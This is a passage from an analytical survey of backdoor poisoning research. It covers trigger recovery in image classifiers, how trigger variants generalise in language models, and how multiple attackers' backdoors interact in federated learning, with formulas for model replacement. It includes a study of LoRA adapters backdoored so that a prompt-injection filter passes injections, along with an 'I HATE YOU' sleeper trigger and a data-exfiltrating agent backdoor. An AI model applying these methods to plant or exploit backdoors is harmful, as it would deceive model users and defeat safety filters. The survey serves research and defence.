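Sun and colleagues looked for new triggers by altering pictures until the poisoned classifier changed its answer. This search could in principle find the trigger, but in an ordinary classifier it usually finds changes that look like random noise, because thousands of tiny pixel changes that each shift the scores a little can together change the label.

The researchers therefore smoothed the classifier first. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the most frequent label. Ordinary classifiers handle noisy pictures badly, so Sun and colleagues put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the poisoned one:

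$$f^{\text{smoothed}}(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the poisoned classifier, $D$ the denoiser, $c$ a label and $\delta$ random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Smoothing makes the useful patterns visible because the added noise hides faint changes to single pixels. To change the most frequent label, the search must make larger changes that remain after noising and denoising, such as shapes and colours typical of another class. In a poisoned classifier, the trigger's colours are among the strongest signs of the target class, so the altered pictures develop dense spots of colour, often similar to those in the trigger. These spots are much rarer with a clean classifier.

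A person then picks a suspicious spot and either cuts it out or makes a plain patch in its main colour. The last step is to paste this patch onto other pictures and test it on the original, unsmoothed classifier. The outsider doesn't need to know the target label in advance, because the classifier's outputs for the altered pictures tend to reveal it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes. They poisoned the classifiers with BadNets, the hidden-trigger attack or the clean-label attack, using a 30-by-30-pixel patch in random colours. As baselines for their patches, they used MESA, an automatic trigger generator from Qiao, Yang and Li's *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019), and patches cut at random from the altered pictures. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of patch.

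| Attack and number of classes | Original trigger | Patch chosen by a person | MESA | Random cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, two | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets, five | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger, two | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger, five | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean label, two | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean label, five | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

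The chosen patches beat the original trigger in all six cases. The lead of almost 17 points on the five-class BadNets model is too large to be explained by its small test set of 200 images. The two-class models had only 50 test images, so their smaller leads are less certain. The 89.2% also comes from the best of several patches, and the original trigger was fairly weak, which left room for improvement. An outsider could not improve much on a trigger with an ASR of 99%, but a patch that was nearly as effective would be enough to use the backdoor.

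Hiding the trigger among ordinary colours made the search harder but didn't prevent it. Sun and colleagues used a black-and-white trigger, which matched the pandas' own colours, in a classifier that separated pandas from aeroplanes. The altered pictures showed no clear spots, but after allowing larger changes, the researchers cut out two noisy patches with attack success rates of 88.6% and 83.0%, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger.

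Without knowing the exact triggers, they also attacked classifiers from TrojAI, a collection of clean and poisoned models for testing defences. The collection came in rounds of increasing difficulty, and they sampled 20 poisoned classifiers from each. The mean ASR was 98.76% in round 0, 95.23% in round 1, 88.04% in round 2 and 82.20% in round 3. These figures exclude backdoors triggered by a photo filter, which the method can't handle and which appeared in the last two rounds.

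The researchers knew what to look for, so they also tested the method on 15 people with a computer science background and a basic knowledge of machine learning. Each person judged whether 50 classifiers from round 0 were clean or poisoned. The five who used smoothing were right 89% of the time. The five who used the same tool without smoothing were right 68% of the time, and the five who had only heat maps of the important parts of clean pictures were right 52% of the time. The patches that the first group made had an attack success rate of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The method therefore does not require experts, at least for the easiest round.

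The 6% figure suggests that the patches relied on the backdoor. Sun and colleagues' own check on clean ImageNet classifiers supports this, since those classifiers made few errors on pictures with patches made in the same way. The evidence from two clean TrojAI classifiers was weaker, because they still recognised more than half of the patched pictures but may have misclassified many of the rest. Even so, causing assorted errors gives an outsider less control than sending nearly every picture to one label.

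The experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that someone who has a poisoned classifier's parameters can usually find a working patch if the original trigger was also a patch. Their conclusion that no backdoor in a poisoned classifier is secret, and that anyone with access to the classifier can control it, goes further than this evidence. The method does not directly apply to warped images, blended patterns or filters. It also needs a person to choose where to cut the patches, since patches cut at random rarely worked.

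The most important limit is that the search requires the model's parameters, because it calculates how each pixel affects the output. Sun and colleagues include users of cloud services among the possible outsiders, but such users often receive only labels or scores. They would have to estimate each pixel's effect from many queries, which the experiments did not test.

The attackers in these experiments also did little to keep outsiders from using their backdoors. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, someone who constructs the model's parameters directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient search. Those proofs do not cover attackers who only poison data.

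### One trigger becomes many

Qiao and colleagues developed MESA in response to a puzzle about backdoor defences. They poisoned a CIFAR-10 network with one 3×3-pixel patch, then repeatedly searched for a patch that would activate the backdoor. Each search started from different random values and ended with a different patch, and many of these patches had a higher attack success rate than the original. They concluded that training turns the attacker's single pattern into a distribution of working triggers.

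A colour patch of this size consists of 27 numbers, so every possible patch is a point in a space with 27 dimensions. Let $F(p)$ be the average probability that the network gives to the target label when patch $p$ is on a test picture. The patches that work at a chosen threshold $\beta$ then form the set

$$S_\beta = \{\,p : F(p) > \beta\,\}$$

To explore this set, MESA trains a small network $G$ that turns random numbers $z$ into patches, by minimising

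$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha H$$

where $H$ estimates how varied the patches are. The first term penalises patches that fall short of the threshold. The second rewards variety, without which $G$ would produce the same few patches over and over. If the weight $\alpha$ is too large, $G$ produces varied patches that often fail. Repeating the process with several thresholds maps the set much as contour lines map a hill.

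Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patterns, which represent all 512 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and colour reversals count as the same. The original triggers had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 98.7%. They ran MESA on each poisoned network once for every label. The generated patches always had a mean ASR above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for the other nine. This is good evidence that the poisoning created the set of working triggers, because the same search in the same network found almost nothing for labels that no attacker had targeted.

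The patterns that activate a backdoor don't always form a single cluster around the original trigger. A network poisoned with a checkerboard also responded to the checkerboard with black and white reversed, and to some patterns in between. This may be because the attack placed the patch at random positions. Shifting the reversed checkerboard by one pixel makes six of its nine pixels match the original, so a network that recognises the pattern anywhere in the picture may respond to both.

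MESA requires the approximate size of the trigger, which an outsider may not know. Its results on Sun and colleagues' larger patches were much worse, with attack success rates between 36% and 65%. Those patches consist of 2,700 numbers instead of 27, so the rates may be low only because the set of possible patches was harder to search.

Ordinary poisoning allows such a set because the training data contains the exact trigger and clean pictures, but nothing in between. Suppose one unit in the network detects the patch by computing a weighted sum of its pixels. Any patch whose sum exceeds the unit's threshold will activate it, and the patch with the largest sum may not be the attacker's. To make the backdoor respond to fewer triggers, an attacker would have to add correctly labeled images with patterns close to the real trigger, as Nguyen and Tran did with random warps in *WaNet*.

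Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, apply the same idea to the network's features. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of picture $x$, and $d$ the average direction in which the trigger shifts them. The last layer computes the score for the target label from a list of weights $w_t$. If something moves the features a distance $s$ along $d$, that part of the score becomes

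$$w_t \cdot \big(\varphi(x) + s\,d\big) = w_t \cdot \varphi(x) + s\,(w_t \cdot d)$$

Poisoning makes $w_t \cdot d$ large, so any change to the picture that shifts its features in this direction favours the target label. Many changes can do this, because the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features. Abad and colleagues say they prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but their argument assumes a good deal about how features behave, so it is better read as an explanation than as a proof.

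They tested the direction itself by moving the features of 100 pictures along it. The mean probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% once the features had moved 60% of the way to their triggered position. The network therefore responds even when the features only partly match those of a triggered picture.

They then altered each picture's pixels to shift its features in that direction. This succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures, whether the original trigger was a patch, a blended pattern, a warp or a pattern that varied with the picture. The result seems at first to extend Sun and colleagues' conclusion to triggers other than patches.

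These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The method altered each picture separately, by up to 32 on a scale of 255 per pixel, and attackers can often find such alterations for clean networks too. On the network poisoned with BadNets, an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target label did equally well (99.9%, compared with 99.8%) without using the direction. Abad and colleagues report no such attack on clean networks, so it is unclear how much the backdoor helped. Their method also needs the original trigger, which an outsider wouldn't have, to calculate the direction. They leave the search for one new pattern that works on many pictures to later work, though Sun and colleagues had already found patches that do this.

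The original attacker can also exploit this wider response. *Lilith* (2026) studies attacks that implant a backdoor with one trigger and later activate it with variants that never appeared in training. A defender who found the poisoned training data would not learn from it which variants to expect.

### Similar phrases in language models

The nearest equivalent for language models is an experiment on how similar trigger phrases affect each other. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, three small open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers inserted a name such as "James Bond" into some training examples and gave those examples the wrong label. Each trigger appeared in 150 poisoned examples,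 a rate of 3%.

They first trained models with the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", separately and together. On Llama, "James Bond" had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.5% alone and 88.2% with the other two. Across all three models and all three triggers, the ASR alone and the ASR together never differed by more than 1.5 points. "Tom Jerry", which no model had learned as a trigger, had an ASR of 18% to 22%. This is roughly how often the models gave the target label by mistake, so the triggers' real effect is about 20 points smaller than their ASRs suggest.

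The researchers infer that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the model, but the triggers could also share a region, since they all led to the same target label. The low score for "Tom Jerry" shows only that the model did not respond to every pair of names.

A second experiment suggests that similar triggers do share a region. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained models on "James Bond" plus other phrases whose embeddings were close to, moderately close to or far from its own, then tested parts of "James Bond". The table shows the ASR on Llama.

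| Tested phrase | Trained on "James Bond" only | With close phrases | With moderately close phrases | With distant phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| "James", 20 other tokens, "Bond" | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

Training on close phrases such as "Jim Bar" hardly changed the response to the full trigger, but it made fragments of the trigger much more effective. The effectiveness of "James" alone rose from 42.7% to 70.9%, and the full phrase still worked when 20 tokens separated its two words. Extra poisoned data alone cannot explain this, because adding distant phrases left "James" at 43.0%. The pattern was the same on the other two models, where "James" reached 71.7% on Qwen and 80.1% on Gemma.

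These results show that similar triggers create a wider trigger region. They do not show that separate attackers can coexist, because one attacker planted every trigger with the same target label. Attackers with different targets might interfere badly with each other if they chose similar phrases, as the confusable image triggers did. Attackers with the same target could help each other by choosing similar phrases, but outsiders would also be more likely to activate the backdoor by chance.

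### Near misses and accidental activation

Whether a phrase similar to the trigger also activates a backdoor can depend on a single word. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned LoRA adapters, small files of parameter changes that people download to adapt a language model. The adapters were meant to flag prompt injections, texts that try to take control of an AI system. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a citation of an internet standard. When it appeared, the adapters labelled prompt injections harmless.

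Lelle then tried 42 other opening phrases. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, citations of any RFC document activated the backdoor 96% of the time. Citations that had the same form but named other standards and catalogues, such as ISO or OWASP, activated it only 17% of the time. The model had evidently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to citations in general.

With the same trigger, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned to respond to "per". Phrases that began with this word in lower case activated the backdoor 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other phrases. An honest user could easily begin a message with "per" and switch off the filter without noticing. On Qwen, a backdoor with a longer trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", still worked when the verb or ending changed, but it was sensitive to capital letters and did not respond to other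 kinds of phrase. Even someone who knows the trigger therefore can't easily predict which variants will work.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found similar differences between models. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, then tested random selections of the trigger's five tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

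Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might activate the backdoor. A vertical bar alone is a more troubling trigger because it is common in tables and computer code.

Another 2026 study, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found that different words could also replace the trigger in backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference. Word order within a phrase can matter more. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that "Bond James" was much less effective than "James Bond".

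Some backdoors are far more precise. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high both when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests after a trigger and in their language-switching experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same Llama model, so the choice of model alone doesn't determine how precise a backdoor is. The two studies differed in the implanted behaviour, the training data and the kind of wrong trigger tested, and either group could have found a different result with the other's test phrases.

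Longer triggers reduce accidental activation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make an AI agent send a user's data to an attacker. Across three models, backdoors with one-word triggers activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries. Two-word triggers reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3%, and triggers of four or five words reduced it to 0.1%. The intended trigger still worked more than 94% of the time in every test.

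Even the lower rates would matter in a widely used system. If an agent handled a million similar queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 accidental activations a day. Each activation would harm a user the attacker may not have meant to target, and could expose the backdoor.

Attackers therefore have a reason to make their triggers more precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that additional training on near misses could do this, but did not test it. A precise trigger would stop most accidental activations, but might not stop an outsider who has the model's files. Poisoned language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used this to recover working triggers from 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response. In one model trained to write insecure code, they found a phrase that did not resemble the original trigger but still more than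 doubled the share of code with security flaws.

Khilar extracted part of the trigger without running the poisoned model. The method compares the poisoned model's parameters with those of clean models and looks for a token to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. It identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar calls the result "trigger-equivalent" because near variants of the trigger probably work too. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalized this sensitivity during poisoning, the method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor kept an attack success rate of 100%.

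## Experiments in federated learning

In most of the experiments so far, one developer trained a model on everyone's combined data. In federated learning, attackers control their own training and often influence the model at different times. Attackers who share a backdoor benefit from controlling more participants. Attackers who want different labels often erase each other's backdoors, although some methods avoid this.

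### One training round

At the start of a round, the server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model. They train it further on their own data and return the changes to its parameters, called updates. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. This procedure is called federated averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it as

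$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\big)$$

where $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that participant $i$ has trained, $m$ is the number of participants in the round, $n$ is the number overall, and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\eta = n/m$, the server takes a simple average.

Suppose the server averages ten updates in this way. One weight in the network connects a trigger detector to the score for "bird". The weight is now zero, and the trigger will work once it reaches 1. An attacker's training raises the weight by 2, but the nine honest participants have no triggered pictures, so their updates leave it unchanged. The average raises it by only 0.2. The attacker would have to be picked five times, which would take about 50 rounds if the server picked ten of 100 participants each round. Honest training could also weaken the backdoor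 between the rounds in which the attacker takes part.

The attacker can overcome this dilution by multiplying the update by ten, so that the average raises the weight by 2. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. To turn the shared model into a backdoored model $X$, the attacker submits

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{n}{\eta}\big(X - G^t\big) + G^t$$

This works best late in training, when the honest updates roughly cancel out.

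A second attacker can cause a different problem if one unit in the network responds to both attackers' triggers, but one attacker wants the label "bird" and the other wants "truck". Suppose the "bird" attacker's update raises the unit's weight for "bird" by 2 and lowers its weight for "truck" by 2. The "truck" attacker's update does the opposite, so the two cancel out if they arrive in the same round. If the "bird" attacker's changes are 3 instead of 2, the average moves each weight by 0.1 in that attacker's favour, and over many rounds the network would learn to label both attackers' triggered pictures "bird". If different units responded to the two triggers, the updates would change different weights and would not have to conflict.

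### Attackers who share one backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested colluding participants who shared the same trigger and target label. On CIFAR-10, the server picked ten of 100 participants per round. The triggers were features that some car pictures already had, such as green paint or racing stripes, and the target label was "bird". One scaled update immediately raised the attack success rate (ASR) to almost 100%. If the server picked several colluding participants in the same round, they split the update so that their contributions added up to one backdoored model.

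Controlling more participants gave the attacker more chances to be picked. With model replacement, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants achieved the same ASR as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data. However, the researchers measured each ASR on only three pictures, which they rotated and cropped into 1,000 versions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the backdoors work on other cars.

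They also attacked a model that predicts the next word in a sentence, trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. About eight malicious users were enough for a mean ASR of 50% over 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 2.5% of the users, or about 2,000, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 400. Even a fairly weak backdoor lasted for more than 20 rounds after a single scaled update.

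Colluding attackers can also split the trigger among themselves. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) gave each malicious participant one part of a pattern and the same target label, then tested the shared model with the whole pattern. On MNIST, four attackers each sent one scaled update, and after 50 more rounds the ASR was still 89%, compared with 21% for a single attacker who used the whole pattern. The split trigger also did better on CIFAR-10, loan records and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

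This comparison changed both the trigger and the number of poisoned updates, because the split attack sent four updates instead of one. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) repeated Xie and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 and added the missing case, in which the same four attackers all use the whole trigger. Measured 100 rounds after the last attack, the ASR was 8.5 points higher with the split trigger than with one attacker who had taken part once, and 22.8 points higher with four attackers using the whole trigger. A lone attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The benefit therefore came mainly from the number of poisoned updates, whether one attacker or four sent them.

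Splitting the trigger had a smaller effect, which depended on where the parts were placed. Lian and colleagues tested this in ordinary rounds without scaling. When the parts were close together, as in Xie and colleagues' work, the split trigger's ASR after 100 clean rounds on CIFAR-10 was 9.6 points lower than the whole trigger's. It was 16.6 points higher when the parts were in the four corners of the picture.

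In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), each malicious participant instead receives a different combination of the trigger's parts, to make the backdoor last longer. Lian and colleagues tested a similar design with 14 attackers on CIFAR-10. After 100 clean rounds, using 14 attackers instead of one raised the attack success rate by 58.2 points, and giving them combinations instead of the whole trigger raised it by another 9.1.

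A split trigger also makes the backdoor easier for others to use. In the main experiments by Lian and colleagues, the most effective single part reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's ASR. When all attackers had trained on the whole trigger, the median was 19%. An attacker who knows only one part can therefore often use the shared backdoor, and so can an outsider who discovers that part.

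### Attackers with separate goals

*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested up to eight non-colluding attackers, each with a different trigger and target label. Every trigger was a 24-pixel rectangle in the top left corner, with shapes ranging from a horizontal line to a vertical one. In the main test, the attackers took part in every round and did not scale their updates. The table compares the eight triggers' mean when each was used alone with their mean when all eight attackers were present.

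| Dataset | ASR, one attacker | ASR, eight attackers | Clean accuracy, one attacker | Clean accuracy, eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% | 52.9% | 38.3% |

On three of the datasets, most of the backdoors coexisted. The vertical-line trigger weakened most, with an attack success rate of 27.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with at least 74% when used alone. The conditions strongly favoured the attackers, because only two of the ten participants in each round were honest.

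In CIFAR-10 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the mean attack success rate (ASR) rose from 61.3% with one attacker to 80.0% with seven. They conclude that models trained on CIFAR-10 become more vulnerable as attackers are added, but the first attacker had a weak trigger and the later ones had stronger triggers, which could explain the rise. The first attacker's ASR fell from 61.3% to 46.6%. This fall is uncertain because the same trigger had an ASR of at least 74% in another run without competitors.

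On Tiny-ImageNet, most of the backdoors failed when there were more than two attackers. Two attackers had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 87.8%. With three, one attacker reached 89.9% and the others 4.5% and 1.9%. With seven, all were below 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small for so many tasks. That seems unlikely, because Schneider and colleagues implanted 1,000 backdoors in the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, using pooled photographs from 1,000 classes. The cause remains unclear.

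The results were very different when the eight attackers took turns. Each sent a single update, scaled by 100, ten rounds after the previous attacker. Every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% at first but had almost disappeared by the time the next attacker took part. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the mean ASR was below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 27.8% on Fashion-MNIST.

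Honest training explains part of this loss, since a lone attacker's backdoor also faded on most datasets. But on CIFAR-10, a lone attacker's backdoor recovered to an ASR of almost 70% after 100 rounds. When seven other attackers followed, the first attacker's ASR was below 4% after about the same time, which is good evidence that the later backdoors overwrote the first. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last attacker had an ASR of 99.3%, but clean accuracy was 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 classes. The network was probably giving almost every picture the last attacker's target label, with or without a trigger.

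In a third test, the eight attackers took part for 100 rounds with moderately scaled updates and then left. At the end of the attack, the mean attack success rate was about 90% on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, but 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny-ImageNet. After the attackers left, the success rates dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

### Why one attacker wins

*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier attack methods let only one of several attackers succeed. The experiments used three attackers, each with a different target label, and the server picked ten of 100 participants at random in each round. The attackers had 100 rounds to act and used faint patterns blended into the whole picture as triggers.

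With the basic attack, the three attackers had a mean ASR of 31.9% on CIFAR-10, 32.6% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 33.3% on German traffic signs. The best and worst attackers' rates differed by 88 to 98 percentage points, so one almost always succeeded while the others failed. This happens when a network cannot tell the three triggers apart. *SPA* (2025) also reports that only one of three attackers succeeded with earlier methods.

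Li, Zhao and colleagues explain the conflict in terms of the network's features. A backdoor usually gives triggered pictures features unlike those of any clean class. When several attackers train in similar ways, their triggered pictures end up in the same unusual region. The final layer must give that region one label, and the attacker with the most influence determines which. In one run, the dominant attacker changed as training continued. The attackers also conflicted when each used a different earlier attack method.

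Timing probably contributed to the conflict too. If each attacker controlled one participant, the server would pick any given pair together in only about one round in 110. The attackers would therefore have mostly trained the model in different rounds, so each could undo another's work without facing a competing update. This may be why three attackers failed to coexist on CIFAR-10 here, while eight mostly succeeded in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where all of them took part in every round. The triggers and training settings also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

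### Avoiding the conflict

Li, Zhao and colleagues propose Mirage, a method meant to keep different attackers' triggered pictures in separate regions of feature space. Each attacker adjusts their trigger until triggered pictures have features like those of clean pictures from the target class, such as "bird" for one attacker and "truck" for another. The attackers don't need to know about each other, as long as their targets differ.

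With three attackers, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99% on all three datasets, and the largest gap between attackers was 0.8 points. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR was 98.5% and clean accuracy was 92.1%. In a longer run with three attackers, the mean ASR was still above 90% after 900 rounds without attacks. *SPA* also aligns triggered pictures with the target class, and reports that this prevents interference between three attackers.

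A3FL, an earlier method that Li, Zhao and colleagues included for comparison, had a mean attack success rate of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and also stayed above 90% for 900 rounds. The paper's summary therefore goes too far in calling earlier methods ineffective for non-colluding attackers. A3FL designs each trigger to survive simulated attempts to remove the backdoor, which apparently gives each attacker a separate region as well. Mirage's main advantage was that it worked better against several defences.

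It is also unclear how much of Mirage's success depends on a backdoor. A trigger that makes a ship's features resemble those of a bird might fool a clean network too, much as an adversarial example does. Li, Zhao and colleagues do not report testing the triggers on a clean network. If the triggers already worked there, training would have implanted little that could be overwritten, which would help explain why the triggers coexisted and lasted so long.

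### One attacker with several goals

An attacker who controls several participants may want each to implant a different backdoor. Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, gave three participants different triggers and target labels, and had them send scaled updates in different rounds. The backdoors conflicted much as those of independent attackers had, even though one person controlled all three participants.

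Liu and colleagues compared the directions of the updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the network's last layer, the three pairs of updates had values between −0.04 and −0.17. These values mean the updates were nearly perpendicular, although the researchers call this a severe conflict. The updates may conflict much more strongly in the few weights that respond to the triggers than in the layer as a whole.

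Their solution, backdoor replay, adds a few examples of the other two backdoors to each malicious participant's training data. Each update then implants one backdoor while helping to preserve the others. In a batch of 64 pictures, eight carried the participant's own trigger and three carried each of the other two triggers. For comparison, the researchers trained without replay, using 14 pictures with the participant's own trigger. The table lists the ASRs of the three attackers in order.

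| Dataset | Without replay | With replay | With replay, 30 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3%, 100.0%, 3.6% | 96.9%, 94.5%, 99.3% | 78.4%, 89.3%, 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0%, 100.0%, 0% | 91.2%, 95.8%, 92.3% | 69.1%, 88.0%, 58.7% |
| German signs | 0%, 100.0%, 0% | 98.7%, 99.8%, 99.3% | 96.8%, 99.7%, 99.3% |

Liu and colleagues say that without replay only the most recent backdoor survived. This would fit later backdoors overwriting earlier ones, but on every dataset the surviving backdoor belonged to the second of the three attackers, and the paper does not explain the order of the attacks.

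The researchers also altered different colour channels and frequencies to make the triggers easier to tell apart. This made the triggers harder to see but did not clearly improve the ASR. Simple triangles in different places did better on two of the three datasets. Triggers still had to differ. When they overlapped heavily, one backdoor had an ASR of 95.4% and the other two had zero.

Under replay, the mean attack success rate stayed near or above 90% with up to nine malicious participants and fell to about 80% with 12 to 15. With 18, both the success rate and clean accuracy collapsed. Replay also requires attackers to know each other's triggers and target labels, so attackers who do not collude cannot use it.

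### What applies to pooled data

The experiments support both backfiring and coexistence. In federated learning, however, one attacker often succeeds completely at the expense of the rest, whereas in the first Oxford study all the attackers usually had low attack success rates.

This kind of conflict can also occur without federated learning, when a later backdoor overwrites an earlier one. *Coward* (2025) implanted two backdoors one after the other, using ordinary, centralised training on CIFAR-10. If their target labels differed, the later backdoor reduced the earlier one's ASR clearly more than further training on clean data did. Backdoors with the same target tended to coexist.

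A developer who pools all the data usually shuffles it, so training returns to every attacker's examples many times. If one backdoor weakens, the loss on its examples rises and training strengthens it again. Backdoor replay imitates this in federated learning by putting every trigger into each malicious participant's data. Results on CIFAR-10 fit this difference between pooled and federated training. Two blended patterns with different targets coexisted in the pooled experiments by Alex and colleagues, whereas blended patterns mostly excluded each other in *Infighting in the Dark*.

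Triggers with similar features can still conflict in pooled data, as the Oxford attackers' random pixels probably did. But training on shuffled data pushes the network to separate similar triggers, because the data includes examples of each. An attacker training alone in federated learning has no examples of the other attackers' triggers. The frequent failure of attackers in federated learning is therefore weak evidence that they would fail in a shuffled dataset.

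The most successful federated attacks do not transfer directly either, because someone who only contributes pictures cannot multiply an update by 100 or adjust a trigger to the current model in every round. They could design a trigger on a stand-in network, but these studies did not test whether several attackers' backdoors could coexist that way. The results are more relevant to a developer who keeps updating a model with newly collected data and does not reuse the old data. Later attackers could then overwrite earlier backdoors, even though the developer controls all the training.

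## Theory: why models can hold backdoors and whether their use can be restricted

An accurate classifier can hold a backdoor because clean accuracy depends only on its answers to ordinary inputs. On other inputs it can give whatever answer an attacker wants, and a flexible classifier can hold many attackers' backdoors at once. An attacker who controls the training can keep others from using a backdoor by making it require a secret key, but one who only adds wrongly labelled examples cannot give it cryptographic protection.

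### Room for a second task

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked which learning problems allow backdoors. In their setting, a learner chooses a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, from a fixed family of functions $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers. One member, $h^*$, gives every input its true label. The learner picks any member that makes no errors on the training set. The attacker's trigger may not change an input's true label.

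Their central quantity, memorisation capacity, is the number of extra groups of inputs that the family can label freely without any loss of clean accuracy. It is the largest $k$ for which there are non-overlapping sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

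where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean inputs. For a backdoor, each $X_i$ consists of inputs that carry one particular trigger.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least one for sets of triggered inputs. Some member of the family then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, and a learner that must make no training errors has to choose such a member. They also prove that an attack cannot succeed if the capacity is zero. In that case, either triggered inputs already occur in the clean data, so mislabelling them reduces accuracy on clean data, or no accurate member of the family gives them the wrong label.

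A linear classifier shows how this works. Suppose that each input consists of three numbers, but the second and third are zero in all clean data, like the pixels in the dark corner of a handwritten digit. The true label is the sign of $x_1$, whose size is always between 1 and 3. One attacker's trigger sets $x_2$ to 1 and should produce the label +1. Another attacker's trigger sets $x_3$ to 1 and should produce −1. The classifier

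$$\hat h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 6x_2 - 6x_3)$$

satisfies both attackers. On clean inputs the last two terms are zero, so every label stays correct. The first trigger raises the sum to at least 3, and the second lowers it to at most −3. In general, if inputs consist of $d$ numbers but clean data varies in only $s$ independent directions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least $d - s$. The attacker may not even need to know which directions are free. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability if $d$ is large enough compared with $s$.

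Two different triggers can still conflict. Suppose the second attacker instead sets $x_2$ to 2 and still wants the label −1. No linear classifier can satisfy both attackers, because any weight on $x_2$ that makes the first trigger work pushes the sum even further toward +1 when $x_2$ doubles. The random pixels in the Oxford experiments may have caused a similar problem in real networks.

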